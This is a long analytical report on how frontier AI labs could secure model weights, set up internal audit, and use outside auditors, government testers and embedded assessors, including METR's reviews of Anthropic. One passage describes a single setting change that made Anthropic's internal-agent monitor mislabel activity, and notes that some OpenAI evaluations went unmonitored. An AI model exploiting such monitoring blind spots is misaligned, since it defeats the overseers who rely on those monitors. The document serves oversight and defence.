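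The discovery also shows why an unreleased model is worth stealing. A thief with either company's model might find the same weaknesses while most of the world still relied on the old cryptography. An open-weight model that reached the same ability three months later would be much less useful to an attacker if defenders had used that time to replace the old cryptography.

### The cost to research speed

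Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the first two of five levels of protection for research insights to be a minimal burden, and the third to be a noticeable one. The top two would probably change how a company works. At the fourth level, staff could work remotely only from approved places and would face strict rules on foreign travel. At the fifth, those working on the most sensitive insights could not work remotely at all, and might have to live on site.

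SL5 could also limit how companies train models. Developers may want to train one model across several data centres, which would then have to exchange large amounts of data. Under the draft standard, any transfer above an enclave's limit would have to travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that sites might exchange updates this way once a day, but concede that such training may not be feasible.

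*Securing AI from exfiltration* describes labs' security teams as trying to improve protection without slowing development. This is understandable, because a company that accepts delays may fall behind competitors that do not. But a company can also lose its lead if someone steals its best model, and weak security can itself cause delays, as it did at OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident.

The experts consulted for the 2026 framework mostly agreed that strong security would be expensive, but disagreed about whether the secrets were worth the cost. A company can protect some assets more strictly than others. It could keep an unreleased model in an enclave and let researchers work much more freely with models that already have open-weight equivalents.

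### Can a company withstand a state alone?

Few people expect a company to stop a leading state's top-priority operation without help. RAND thinks SL5 will probably require assistance from the national security community. Private employers can't vet staff as thoroughly as a government can, and Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting could ever be enough. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach SL5.

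Governments can also do things that no company can, such as sharing classified warnings or threatening to retaliate. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society to rank possible improvements. Respondents ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI as the most important.

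Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI labs and could profit from several of the recommendations. They disclose this, and independent reviewers checked the paper for bias. Irregular is also the contractor that left internet access open during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, so hiring specialists does not guarantee good security.

Government agencies also suffer serious breaches. RAND's examples include US intelligence agencies, which have lost some of their own hacking tools. A government with access to a lab's systems could also threaten their security, and RAND warns that weights are much harder to protect in a country whose intelligence services operate against domestic targets. Companies may therefore want a government's warnings and vetting without giving its agencies access to their weights.

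A company can do much of the work needed to reach SL4 itself, though it would need staff with experience of state attackers and would have to accept slower research. SL5 takes longer because secure buildings and specialised chips take years to prepare. The task force wants labs to begin the slowest parts now, so that they could reach SL5 within six months of deciding they need it.

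## Internal audit

Internal audit is a team inside a company that checks whether the company's risk management, controls and governance work. It is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board of directors, usually through its audit committee. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, takes this definition from the audit profession.

Suppose the developer of a model called Tern decides that only 30 employees may copy the model's weights. The security team sets up the accounts and is responsible for enforcing the limit. An internal auditor gets a list of the accounts that can actually copy the weights, counts 41 and tells the board. She doesn't close the extra 11 accounts herself, because she would then have to check her own work at the next audit.

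As the profession uses the term, internal auditors examine how a company manages risk and report to its board. They can be employees or an outside firm. People outside corporate governance often use "internal audit" more loosely, for any check by a company's own staff. A researcher who reviews a colleague's test scores is doing an internal audit only in this looser sense, since she is examining one piece of work and not reporting to the board.

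*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) traces internal audit back to the 1930s. The practice is now standard in listed companies, financial firms and public bodies. Its main product is assurance, an evidence-backed statement that the company's controls are effective.

### The Three Lines Model

Large companies spread responsibility for risk across many teams, such as legal, compliance and cybersecurity. Two teams may then do the same job while nobody does another. The Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's global association, publishes the Three Lines Model to prevent this:

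- **The first line** builds and sells the product, and is ultimately responsible for managing its risks.
- **The second line** gives the first line expert help, but also monitors and challenges it.
- **The third line** is internal audit. It takes no part in the company's core work and tells the board whether the other two lines are doing theirs.

At Tern's developer, the lines might look like this:

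| Team | Place in the model | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers who train Tern and run its misuse filter | First line | They create the risk and operate the controls |
| Safety researchers who teach Tern to refuse dangerous requests | First line | They build part of the product |
| Staff who attack Tern before release (red team) | Usually second line | They challenge the engineers' work, but report to managers |
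| Compliance staff who track whether teams follow the safety framework | Second line | They monitor the company on management's behalf |
| A team that checks whether the red team had enough time and whether managers acted on its results | Third line, if it reports to the board | It checks the other two lines |
| Outside auditors and regulators | Outside the three lines | They don't work for the company's management |

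A sceptical team belongs to the third line, internal audit, only if it is independent of management and reports to the board. Anthropic, for example, has a team whose job is to demonstrate ways in which the company's alignment methods could fail. An auditor would ask similar questions, but the team would count as internal audit only if it met both conditions.

The board isn't the third line, even if all its members are independent. Directors who meet a few times a year can't read access logs or interview engineers, so they need auditors to do it.

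The model also separates two kinds of report, and the board needs both to judge how serious a risk is. A chief risk officer might tell the board that the risk of someone stealing Tern's weights is low. The chief audit executive, who runs internal audit, might then add that this estimate relies on a security test from two years ago.

Many boards divide oversight between a risk committee, which considers what risks the company faces and how much risk it should accept, and an audit committee, which oversees the accounts and the auditors. One committee could do both jobs at an AI lab, but it would need members who understand model evaluations as well as members who can read a balance sheet.

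Most listed companies use the Three Lines Model, according to Schuett, though it has critics. He also cites studies that link internal audit with stronger controls, less fraud and better financial performance. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because well-run companies may be more likely to have good auditors, and none of the studies is about a frontier AI developer.

### Schuett's argument

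Schuett, who also led the 2023 survey in which 44 of 51 experts backed internal audit, argues that frontier developers need it. His case depends on four premises:

1. A lab's risk practices can fail without the people in charge noticing.
2. The board depends on executives for information about those practices.
3. An independent team inside the company can find the failures.
4. The company will act on what the team finds.

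Model evaluations can mislead a lab in ways that are hard to notice. Schuett adds that staff may never have tested for some dangerous ability, and that the people who run the tests often built the model and want to release it. Safety frameworks can also fail unnoticed. Pausing a release is so expensive that staff have a strong incentive to judge their safeguards adequate, and they may follow the framework only on paper.

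The incidents of 2026 support this premise. OpenAI had monitors that might have prevented the Hugging Face break-in but was not running them on the evaluations involved, and Anthropic took about three months to discover that some of its test environments were open to the internet.

Schuett argues that internal audit would add to the work of a lab's red teams, safety researchers and outside evaluators, because existing checks mostly concern models and hardly any concern how the company governs itself. Duplication is still a real problem, since boards that receive too many uncoordinated reports can suffer from what auditors call assurance fatigue, and may still miss a gap that each checker assumed somebody else was covering. Schuett therefore wants the different checkers to share terms, threat models and results, and to combine their reports where they can. His argument is a good one in OpenAI's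 case, because the problem there was where the company had switched its monitors on, and no test of a model's abilities would have revealed that.

Most directors work part-time and get their information from executives, who may tell the board what it wants to hear. For this reason, auditors often describe themselves as the board's "eyes and ears". Schuett gives the example of OpenAI's board, which fired chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023. Its members reportedly felt he had withheld important information and even lied to them. Schuett warns that many details are not public and that it is hard to tell whether internal audit would have changed anything.

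The same episode shows that a well-informed board can be weak. After staff criticism and a public outcry, directors had to resign and Altman returned. Documented findings from an independent team might have helped the directors explain their decision, but would not have given the board more power over staff and investors who wanted Altman back.

Few people understand both frontier AI and auditing, and Schuett concedes that nobody has yet written an audit method for frontier AI. Any such method would also go out of date quickly. He suggests that labs train some auditors in AI and some AI governance specialists in auditing. The shortage matters more for audits that take rare expertise, such as judging whether a virology test is realistic, than for simpler ones, such as comparing a list of accounts with a rule.

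Auditors may also find less than they should because executives influence them informally. An auditor who hopes for a senior job in the company has a reason to be lenient, whatever the formal reporting lines are. Schuett calls independence a continuing challenge for every internal audit function. He recommends outside auditors and independent red teams as a complement, but does not claim that they solve the problem.

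Other internal audits go wrong by checking documents instead of what people do. The credit agency Equifax had risk registers and policies for handling incidents, but in 2017 hackers exploited known security flaws that it had failed to fix. An auditor who had only asked to see the policies could have given the company a good report.

The weakest premise of internal audit is that managers will act on the findings. Nick Leeson, a trader at the British bank Barings, both made trades and ran the office that recorded them. The bank's internal auditors examined his operation in 1994. They missed the account in which he was hiding his losses, but they warned that one person should not hold both jobs. Managers left him in both, and in February 1995 losses of more than £800 million destroyed the bank.

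A lab's board can replace executives who ignore an audit, but directors also want the company to make money. Schuett accepts that audits slow companies down. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, and he thinks auditors would probably have found flaws in its risk assessment, which could have delayed the release by weeks or months. He argues that a delay can be in a company's own interest, and gives the example of Alphabet, which lost $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. But auditors who examine risk management would not normally check a chatbot's answers before a demonstration. OpenAI's two-week pause in training after the Hugging Face incident is a better example, because an audit of where the company used its monitors might have prevented it.

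Internal audit could also help employees who see something wrong. Schuett imagines an engineer who believes a model is starting to seek power, and a research lead who threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. An auditor could take the concern to the board without making dangerous technical details public. The OpenAI employees who warned executives about poor monitoring could also have used an internal audit function to bypass those executives. Schuett acknowledges that auditors do not typically receive such complaints.

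The argument therefore makes a strong case that labs need someone to check their risk practices, but a weaker one that checking would change what they do. Schuett doesn't want to rely on companies adopting internal audit voluntarily. He expects frontier AI to need regulation eventually, which might make internal audit mandatory.

### How a lab could set up internal audit

Schuett left the practical details open. Gomez and colleagues address them by asking who should do the audits and how often, what auditors should examine, and what they should be allowed to see. They base their design on other industries' experience and do not test it at a lab.

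**Scope.** They divide audits into three levels:

| Level | Example for Tern | How quickly findings go out of date | Disruption to releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model** | Do the hacking tests measure what Tern can really do? | Quickly, as new jailbreaks and models appear | High |
| **System** | Would the company notice an intruder copying the weights? | More slowly | Medium |
| **Governance** | Did the right people approve Tern's release, with the right information? | Slowest | Low |

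None of these audits is enough alone. A model audit reveals little about theft. An audit of the company's systems can establish whether staff would notice a jailbreak, but not how often jailbreaks succeed. A governance audit is the cheapest, but it can describe a sensible approval process and miss that the approved filters don't work.

An in-house audit team knows the company's systems and can work without sharing secrets outside the company, but outsiders may doubt its independence. An outside firm is quick to hire and looks more independent, but it needs access to sensitive data, knows less about the technology and may want to sell the company other services. Gomez and colleagues prefer a mixture, in which a chief audit executive inside the company runs the work and brings in specialists for particular audits.

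A company can change how it staffs internal audit as it grows. The British bank Monzo outsourced its internal audit completely in 2018, later combined outsourced and in-house work, and had brought most of it in-house by 2024. A lab that recruits auditors from its own safety teams would need a cooling-off period, so that nobody audits a control they recently designed.

**Access.** Auditors normally expect unrestricted access to whatever they need. At a frontier lab, this would make the auditors themselves a security risk. Gomez and colleagues distinguish four kinds of information:

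| Kind | Examples | What auditors can't judge without it |
|---|---|---|
| **Structural** | Organisation charts, board minutes | Who is responsible for what |
| **Procedural** | Test methods, system documentation | Whether a control is well designed |
| **Operational** | Interviews, incident records | Whether people use the control as intended |
| **Technical** | Logs, test results, model weights | Whether automated controls work, and what the model can do |

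Companies can easily withhold operational information because it is embarrassing, but auditors who rely on written procedures can miss the most important failures. At Boeing, audits of the work itself found that staff systematically failed to follow documented procedures.

A lab could let auditors examine technical information in clean rooms, which are secure spaces they can't remove material from, or it could limit how much they see and for how long. OpenAI did something similar when it gave Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, limited access to the written reasoning of two of its models.

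If auditors still can't see enough evidence, they should offer only "limited assurance" and explain what was missing. Otherwise, a board may not realize that a finding of "no problem" covers only the documents that managers gave the auditors.

Companies typically audit their riskiest areas once a year. Gomez and colleagues estimate that major model releases are roughly 110 days apart, so a lab on an annual cycle could release three models between audits. They suggest keeping annual audits for things that change slowly, such as who can approve a release, and reviewing the overall plan at least quarterly. After an incident, auditors could do a focused review in six to eight weeks.

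Software could also check some controls continuously. This would suit simple questions that need frequent checking, such as whether anyone outside an approved list has opened the weights, though someone would then need to audit the software.

The auditors themselves would probably be a small expense for a frontier lab. The paper's sample plan allows 100 days for an audit of hacking evaluations, 100 for misuse filters and 80 for incident response. If an auditor works 220 days a year, these three audits would keep fewer than two people busy. A full programme would cover much more and would also take time from engineers and safety staff, who are harder to replace.

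Labs also have a legal reason to consider internal audit. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to assign someone to provide assurance about how they manage the most serious risks, and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. Internal audit is one way to do this, but companies can choose another.

### One audit from start to finish

Suppose Tern's developer wants to know whether it runs its safety tests on the models it releases. It could fail to do so without any dishonesty if engineers finish the tests, fix a small flaw with a little more training, and release the corrected version untested.

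The auditor first needs a criterion, or a rule to judge the company against. Tern's developer has one in its safety framework, which requires the company to test the exact version it releases or, if the version has changed since testing, to record why the results still apply. If there were no such rule, the auditor would report its absence as her first finding.

She then has to decide what counts as a version. Tern's behaviour depends on its filters and standing instructions as well as its weights, so she includes all three. Each file has a checksum, a short code calculated from the file's contents that almost certainly changes if anyone changes the file. She can therefore compare checksums to see whether the weights on the company's servers are the ones it tested, without seeing the weights themselves. This avoids much of the security problem.

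Next, the auditor reads the release procedure and interviews the people who use it to find out whether it could work as written. She also checks whether it works in practice by looking at what happened to the company's 40 releases in the past year, including updates.

She considers checking a random sample of 10. But if 4 of the 40 releases broke the rule, the chance that her sample would include none of them is:

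(36/40) × (35/39) × … × (27/31) ≈ 0.30, or 30%

A computer can compare checksums in seconds, so she checks all 40. She takes the checksums directly from the servers and test records, not from a spreadsheet the release team prepared for her.

In 33 releases, the codes match. In four others they differ, but the evaluation team recorded a good reason the results still applied. In the remaining three they differ without explanation. One of these three had two extra days of training after the tests, and customers are still using it.

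The interviews show that the problem came from the release form, which asks, "Have the evaluations been completed?" without specifying which version. Staff truthfully answered yes because someone had completed them on an earlier version. Disciplining the person who filled in the form would not prevent this from happening again.

The auditor tells the board committee about the untested model immediately. Her full report follows two weeks later, in a format similar to one that Gomez and colleagues suggest:

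| Part of the report | Content |
|---|---|
| **Rating** | High |
| **Finding** | Three of 40 releases went out without tests of the final version or a recorded reason |
| **Impact** | The company may have released dangerous abilities or weak safeguards without knowing |
| **Recommendation** | Test the three versions now, and make the release software block any version whose codes don't match |
| **Management's response** | Agrees, and will finish the tests in one week and the software in two months |
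| **Owner** | Head of engineering |

Management could also reject the recommendation, perhaps because automatic blocking would delay urgent security fixes. The board committee would then have to side with the auditor or management, or ask for an emergency exception that leaves a record. If the auditor reported to the head of engineering instead of the board, the head of engineering could settle the disagreement alone.

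Three months later, she follows up and finds that all nine releases since the change have matching codes. That is weak evidence that the software works, because engineers may have been more careful. She therefore asks an engineer to submit a dummy model with the wrong code, and closes the finding only after the software blocks it.

The audit establishes whether the company tested the right models, but not whether the tests were any good. A company could pass by running a useless test on the right version. Checking the quality of the tests would require a separate, much harder audit by someone who understands hacking or virology.

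### Is the promised "internal team" internal audit?

Six companies that signed a White House accord in September 2026 have agreed to form an internal team by the end of the year. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying the companies promised to "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety".

Monitoring a model's safety is normally a job for the first or second line. The accord itself describes something closer to internal audit. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord calls for an internal team to check that controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that the company fixes any problems. A team that did only what the December wording describes could monitor Tern without checking whether the company's monitoring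 works.

The definition also depends on whom the team reports to. According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), an independent committee of each company's board is to receive reports from the teams that operate the controls and from internal and external auditors. This would suit internal audit well. But the passages that webindia123 reports do not require the internal team to be independent of executives, so a company could set it up in several ways:

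| What the team does | Whom it reports to | Internal audit? |
|---|---|---|
| Runs Tern's monitors | Head of research | No, it operates the controls |
| Checks whether the monitors work | Chief executive, who briefs the board | No, an executive decides what the board hears |
| Checks the monitors and repairs them | Board committee | Not fully, because it will later check its own repairs |
| Checks the monitors and leaves repairs to managers | Board committee, which also appoints the team's head | Yes |

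A team that reports to the chief executive could still find serious problems, and a chief executive who wants to know about them may fix them faster than a committee would. But the team would be second-line, and calling it internal audit could do harm if directors then believed they had an independent source of information.

The accord's requirement that the team ensure problems are "remediated" is similarly ambiguous. The team could return to check that the problems have been fixed, as in the Tern example, or it could fix them itself and lose its independence.

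The order of the deadlines is also awkward. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists December 31 as the deadline for setting up the internal audit team, but the companies only "aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by January 31, 2027. Unless a company already has a suitable committee, its new team may spend its first month answering to executives. That arrangement can be hard to change once the team has a manager, a budget and a routine.

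Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the companies had also agreed that their boards would independently review auditors' reports (The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'* (2026)). This is valuable, but directors who only read reports depend on whoever chose the auditors' questions. A board committee that approves the audit plan can ask about areas executives would prefer not to have examined.

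### What is publicly known about each lab

In 2023, the leading labs had no publicly known audit function, board risk committee or chief risk officer, though Schuett noted that they might have such structures but not disclose them, or might call them something else.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* later scored what twelve companies had written in their safety frameworks. Seven got 0% for internal audit, and the highest score was 50%. The table covers the larger developers, with the other arrangements that the assessment found most relevant:

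| Company | Score for internal audit | What the framework offered | Other checks on management |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Microsoft** | 50% | Company-wide rules that include independent internal audit | A Chief Responsible AI Officer with loosely defined duties |
| **Anthropic** | 25% | Independent validation and compliance reviews, but no audit function | A Responsible Scaling Officer, and reports to the board |
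| **Google DeepMind** | 10% | Reviews by unnamed governance bodies | No dedicated risk officer |
| **xAI** | 10% | Reviews of its own compliance, without independence | No dedicated risk officer |
| **OpenAI** | 0% | Nothing on internal audit | A Safety Advisory Group that advises executives |
| **Meta** | 0% | Nothing on internal audit | A leadership team that takes part in decisions |
| **Amazon** | 0% | Nothing on internal audit | Reports to senior executives when a model crosses a threshold |
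| **Nvidia** | 0% | Nothing on internal audit | Risk teams with authority to intervene |

These scores measure what companies promised in one kind of document in 2025, not what they did. Even Microsoft's score is uncertain, because its auditors might check only whether staff followed the procedure, not whether the procedure controls the risk.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group scored 90% as an advisory committee, the best result of the twelve. It reviews evidence about a model's abilities and recommends what to do. But executives can make decisions without it, so it belongs in the second line of the Three Lines Model. In 2024, OpenAI's board set up a safety and security committee that can delay a release. It would make sense for internal auditors to report to such a committee, but it can't replace them, because without them directors would still depend on executives for most of what they know.

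Anthropic is unusual in having a Long-Term Benefit Trust that elects most of its board. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with backgrounds in areas such as AI safety, national security and public policy. The trust does not audit anything itself, but it could make an audit function more effective by choosing directors who want to hear bad news. Trustees who wanted to know whether Anthropic's safeguards worked would have the same problem as a part-time board.

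Despite their low scores, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia probably have internal auditors. All three are listed on the stock market, as are Microsoft and Google's parent company, and internal audit is standard in listed companies. But the profession has traditionally focused on finance. Google's auditors may be very good at checking how the company records advertising revenue but may never have checked whether Google DeepMind tested the version of Gemini that it released. A large company could therefore begin by giving its existing audit team a new mandate and a few AI specialists, which should be easier than creating a new team.

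## Outside auditors, government testers and embedded assessors

Internal auditors report to a company's own board, and their findings usually stay inside the company. A hospital deciding whether to buy the hypothetical model Tern couldn't read them. Outsiders can check a developer in four main ways:

| | Who usually pays | What they may see | What they may publish | Can they stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
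| **Contracted evaluation** | The developer, or the evaluator's donors | The model, mostly through an interface | Whatever the contract allows | No |
| **Government testing** | Taxpayers | The model, often before release | Whatever the government chooses | No, though other officials may have the power |
| **External audit** | Usually the company | Non-public information about models, security and decisions | A summary or redacted report, while the board gets the full one | No, but they can refuse to support the company's claims |
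| **Embedded assessment** | The company or donors | Systems, staff and documents, much as an employee would | A report, after the company has removed sensitive details | No, but they may be able to go to the board |

The same organisation can do several of these. METR's list of publications includes a pre-release test of GPT-5.6 Sol, reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and work inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. A reader who knows only that METR checked a company therefore can't tell how deep the check was.

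Suppose Tern's developer claims to monitor everything Tern does inside the company. An evaluator who can use Tern only through an interface can't test that claim. An external auditor can compare it with the company's records, and an embedded assessor can stage a harmless attack and check whether the developer detects it.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues want external auditors both to verify what a company says about safety and to judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. In January 2026 they proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves. They define the levels in general terms, and the third column shows what these could mean for Tern:

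| Level | What the audit can establish | What Tern's auditor might need | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AAL-1** | Mostly the properties of one system, relying heavily on information from the company | Access to Tern, the company's test results and answers to questions | Yes, this is the peak of current practice |
| **AAL-2** | Risks across the company, with less reliance on its statements | Staff interviews, records of release decisions and enough inside access to check the main claims | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
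| **AAL-3** | The full range of systems, processes and risks, with fewer assumptions | Ways to check that the records are complete, such as logs that staff can't edit | No |
| **AAL-4** | That the company is not deceiving the auditors about anything significant | Proof that no hidden version of Tern exists | No |

If Tern's developer says it uses 40% of its chips for research, an auditor at the lowest level may have to accept the figure. An auditor who had to rule out deception would need to measure what the chips were doing, including any the company had not mentioned.

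An audit can also go out of date within days. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to include the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. A favourable finding about Tern's misuse filter might lapse if the company retrained the filter or gave Tern new tools.

Illinois' SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with its rules, according to Charnock and colleagues. The six companies that signed the White House accord have pledged to work with independent external "auditors or evaluators", according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Because the pledge allows either, a contracted evaluation could be enough to keep it.

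### Government testing

Government testers don't depend on a developer for their salaries, and they can use secret information about weapons and foreign hackers. The UK's AI Security Institute began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Department of Commerce.

The American and British AI safety institutes have both relied on developers for access to models. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the American institute access to major new models before and after release. The two institutes then jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet's skills in biology, hacking and software development, and how well its safeguards held. They published the results about four weeks after Anthropic released the model, so its first users didn't have them when deciding whether to trust it.

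Claude Fable 5 was released in June 2026 despite the British institute's progress towards a universal jailbreak. Three days later, the American agencies' parent department restricted the model, even though the agencies had approved it. The testers had no power to restrict it themselves.

An executive order that month set up a voluntary federal review of frontier models, but the government withheld the text of the review's terms. Outsiders therefore can't tell what the reviewers may see, how long they have or what happens if they object. Secrecy about test results can be justified because detailed results may help an attacker, but secrecy about the review's rules is much harder to justify.

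"Voluntary" may also mean little here. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to about 20 partners at the government's request while Anthropic's best public model was offline under a government order. A company that has just seen a competitor's model ordered offline has a strong reason to accept requests it could legally refuse.

### Assessors inside the companies

An embedded assessor usually works in the developer's offices, with access like that of staff who do similar work. Charnock and colleagues describe METR's three-week pilot at Anthropic in March 2026 as the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer. One METR employee attacked part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents and found that changing a single setting made it mislabel an agent's activity. The monitors were then much less likely to check that activity. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without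 specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

METR and Redwood Research had only six days on site at OpenAI when they investigated the Hugging Face incident. They couldn't query the model involved or look directly at the infrastructure data. There was so much material that they left a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. In October, one employee from each organisation spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses.

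Longer arrangements began that autumn. On October 15, Anthropic announced that it was giving a six-member METR team employee-like access. The team has company hardware, a workspace and nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto the team's reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

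In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit that builds tools for examining AI systems) and Goodfire (a company that studies models' internal workings) (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, 2026). Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

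Four assessors can examine more than one assessor can, but they may miss a danger outside their agreed scope. Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI monitored most of its staff's use of coding agents but not the evaluations involved in the attack. An assessor whose scope was coding agents could have found good monitoring there and missed the unmonitored evaluations.

Publication delays matter most just before a release. If an assessor finds a flaw a week before launch and agrees to wait a month to publish, customers will have used the model for about three weeks before they can read about it. OpenAI can only request a delay, but an assessor that hopes to be invited back may find it hard to refuse.

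### Seven design questions

Charnock and colleagues published their paper in September 2026, before most of these terms were public. It sets out seven things that a developer and its assessors need to settle:

| Question | Main options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| **What do assessors examine?** | Monitoring of internal agents, limits on what agents can do, model alignment | At least all three |
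| **How do they get information?** | Systems, staff, documents | All three, with reasons for any refusal |
| **How long do they stay?** | A fixed period, a flexible one, continuously | Continuously |
| **When do they assess?** | When the developer chooses, at intervals, after certain events, unannounced | All the time, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| **What are the terms?** | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | Agree on all of them in advance |
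| **What do they publish?** | Nothing, a statement that a review took place, a summary, a detailed report | A detailed report at least every three months |
| **Who hears about serious concerns?** | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, the board, a government | A senior employee, then the board or a similar body, and eventually a government if those fail |

Developers have reason to hesitate, since an assessor who works in the office may overhear plans unrelated to the assessment and could later join a competitor. Charnock and colleagues suggest waiting periods like the one-year restriction on some senior American bank examiners. An assessor's own computers can also be vulnerable. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Working on the developer's machines reduces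 that risk.

Legal exposure is harder to avoid. A court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach, and a court could also order a lab to hand over an assessment. While embedded assessments remain voluntary, companies that invite assessors take on a legal risk that more secretive competitors avoid.

One of the paper's suggestions for reducing the risk is that contracts could let a developer withdraw before the assessors publish. This would do more harm than good, because a company with something serious to hide would have the most reason to withdraw, and the public would see mainly the favourable assessments. At the very least, assessors would need the right to announce that the company had withdrawn.

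### What METR found in Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of its evidence was a survey of how staff used the model. METR (2026) concluded that the survey showed little about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and coarse questions. It also noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests. It would probably have disagreed if the report had been its only evidence.

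In the public version of its August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above two.

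METR had access to the private version and based its own figure of 1.97 on one of Anthropic's leading indicators. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording wasn't shown to be false, but it understated how close Anthropic was to the threshold of two in its own policy, since "not yet by a factor of 2" could mean 1.3 as easily as 1.97.

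METR found this by comparing Anthropic's public statements with what the company had written privately, so no test of a released model would have revealed it. However, readers of the August report had to wait until November 5 for the correction. Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, though there is no public evidence that METR's work prompted the announcement.

### Evidence that readers can't see

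The same day, METR published a larger assessment of how much faster Anthropic's models were improving. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment from Anthropic but used its models for free.

| Basis for the estimate | Rate of improvement compared with before October 2025 |
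|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's benchmark scores | 1.9 times (95% range 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same scores, with other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |

The public benchmark results are compatible with anything from a slight acceleration to nearly a tripling. METR's judgement also rests on evidence that Anthropic redacted. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the redactions cover METR's reasons for thinking that AI now causes most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of what might slow progress down. Readers therefore can't check the parts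 that matter most for predicting what happens next.

METR acknowledged that readers would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". It had secured the right to say when Anthropic redacted something and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

METR also depended on Anthropic for evidence. Brinsa reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. METR used the company's scores for those models and did not run its own tests. METR had much deeper access than an outside evaluator normally gets, but far from enough to rule out deception.

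Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to move faster. This argument is serious because publishing ways to speed up AI research could increase the danger that METR was assessing. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive mattered.

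Outside assessments can be published without heavy redaction. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR reported that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. Someone without a commercial interest could still check evidence that is too valuable to publish. Brundage and colleagues propose sending unredacted audit reports to boards and sometimes regulators, and Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena METR's full report.

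### Can a guest be independent?

Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR does well on financial independence, having announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But only Anthropic can give METR access to the company's unreleased models and internal records.

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and any authority it has over Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic allows. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. SE Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably force METR to withdraw.

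Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners who work permanently inside some banks. The team has similar access but less power, because American law gives bank examiners a right to be there, while METR's staff need Anthropic's permission.

An imaginary example shows how much this could matter. Suppose there is a 30% chance that Tern's developer has a serious safety problem, and an assessor would find it 80% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If the assessor reports no problem, the chance that there is one falls to about 8%:

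(0.30 × 0.20) / (0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70) ≈ 0.08

If the assessor fears losing access and keeps quiet about half of what it finds, it reports only 40% of serious problems. The chance that a problem remains after a clean report is then about 20%:

(0.30 × 0.60) / (0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70) ≈ 0.20

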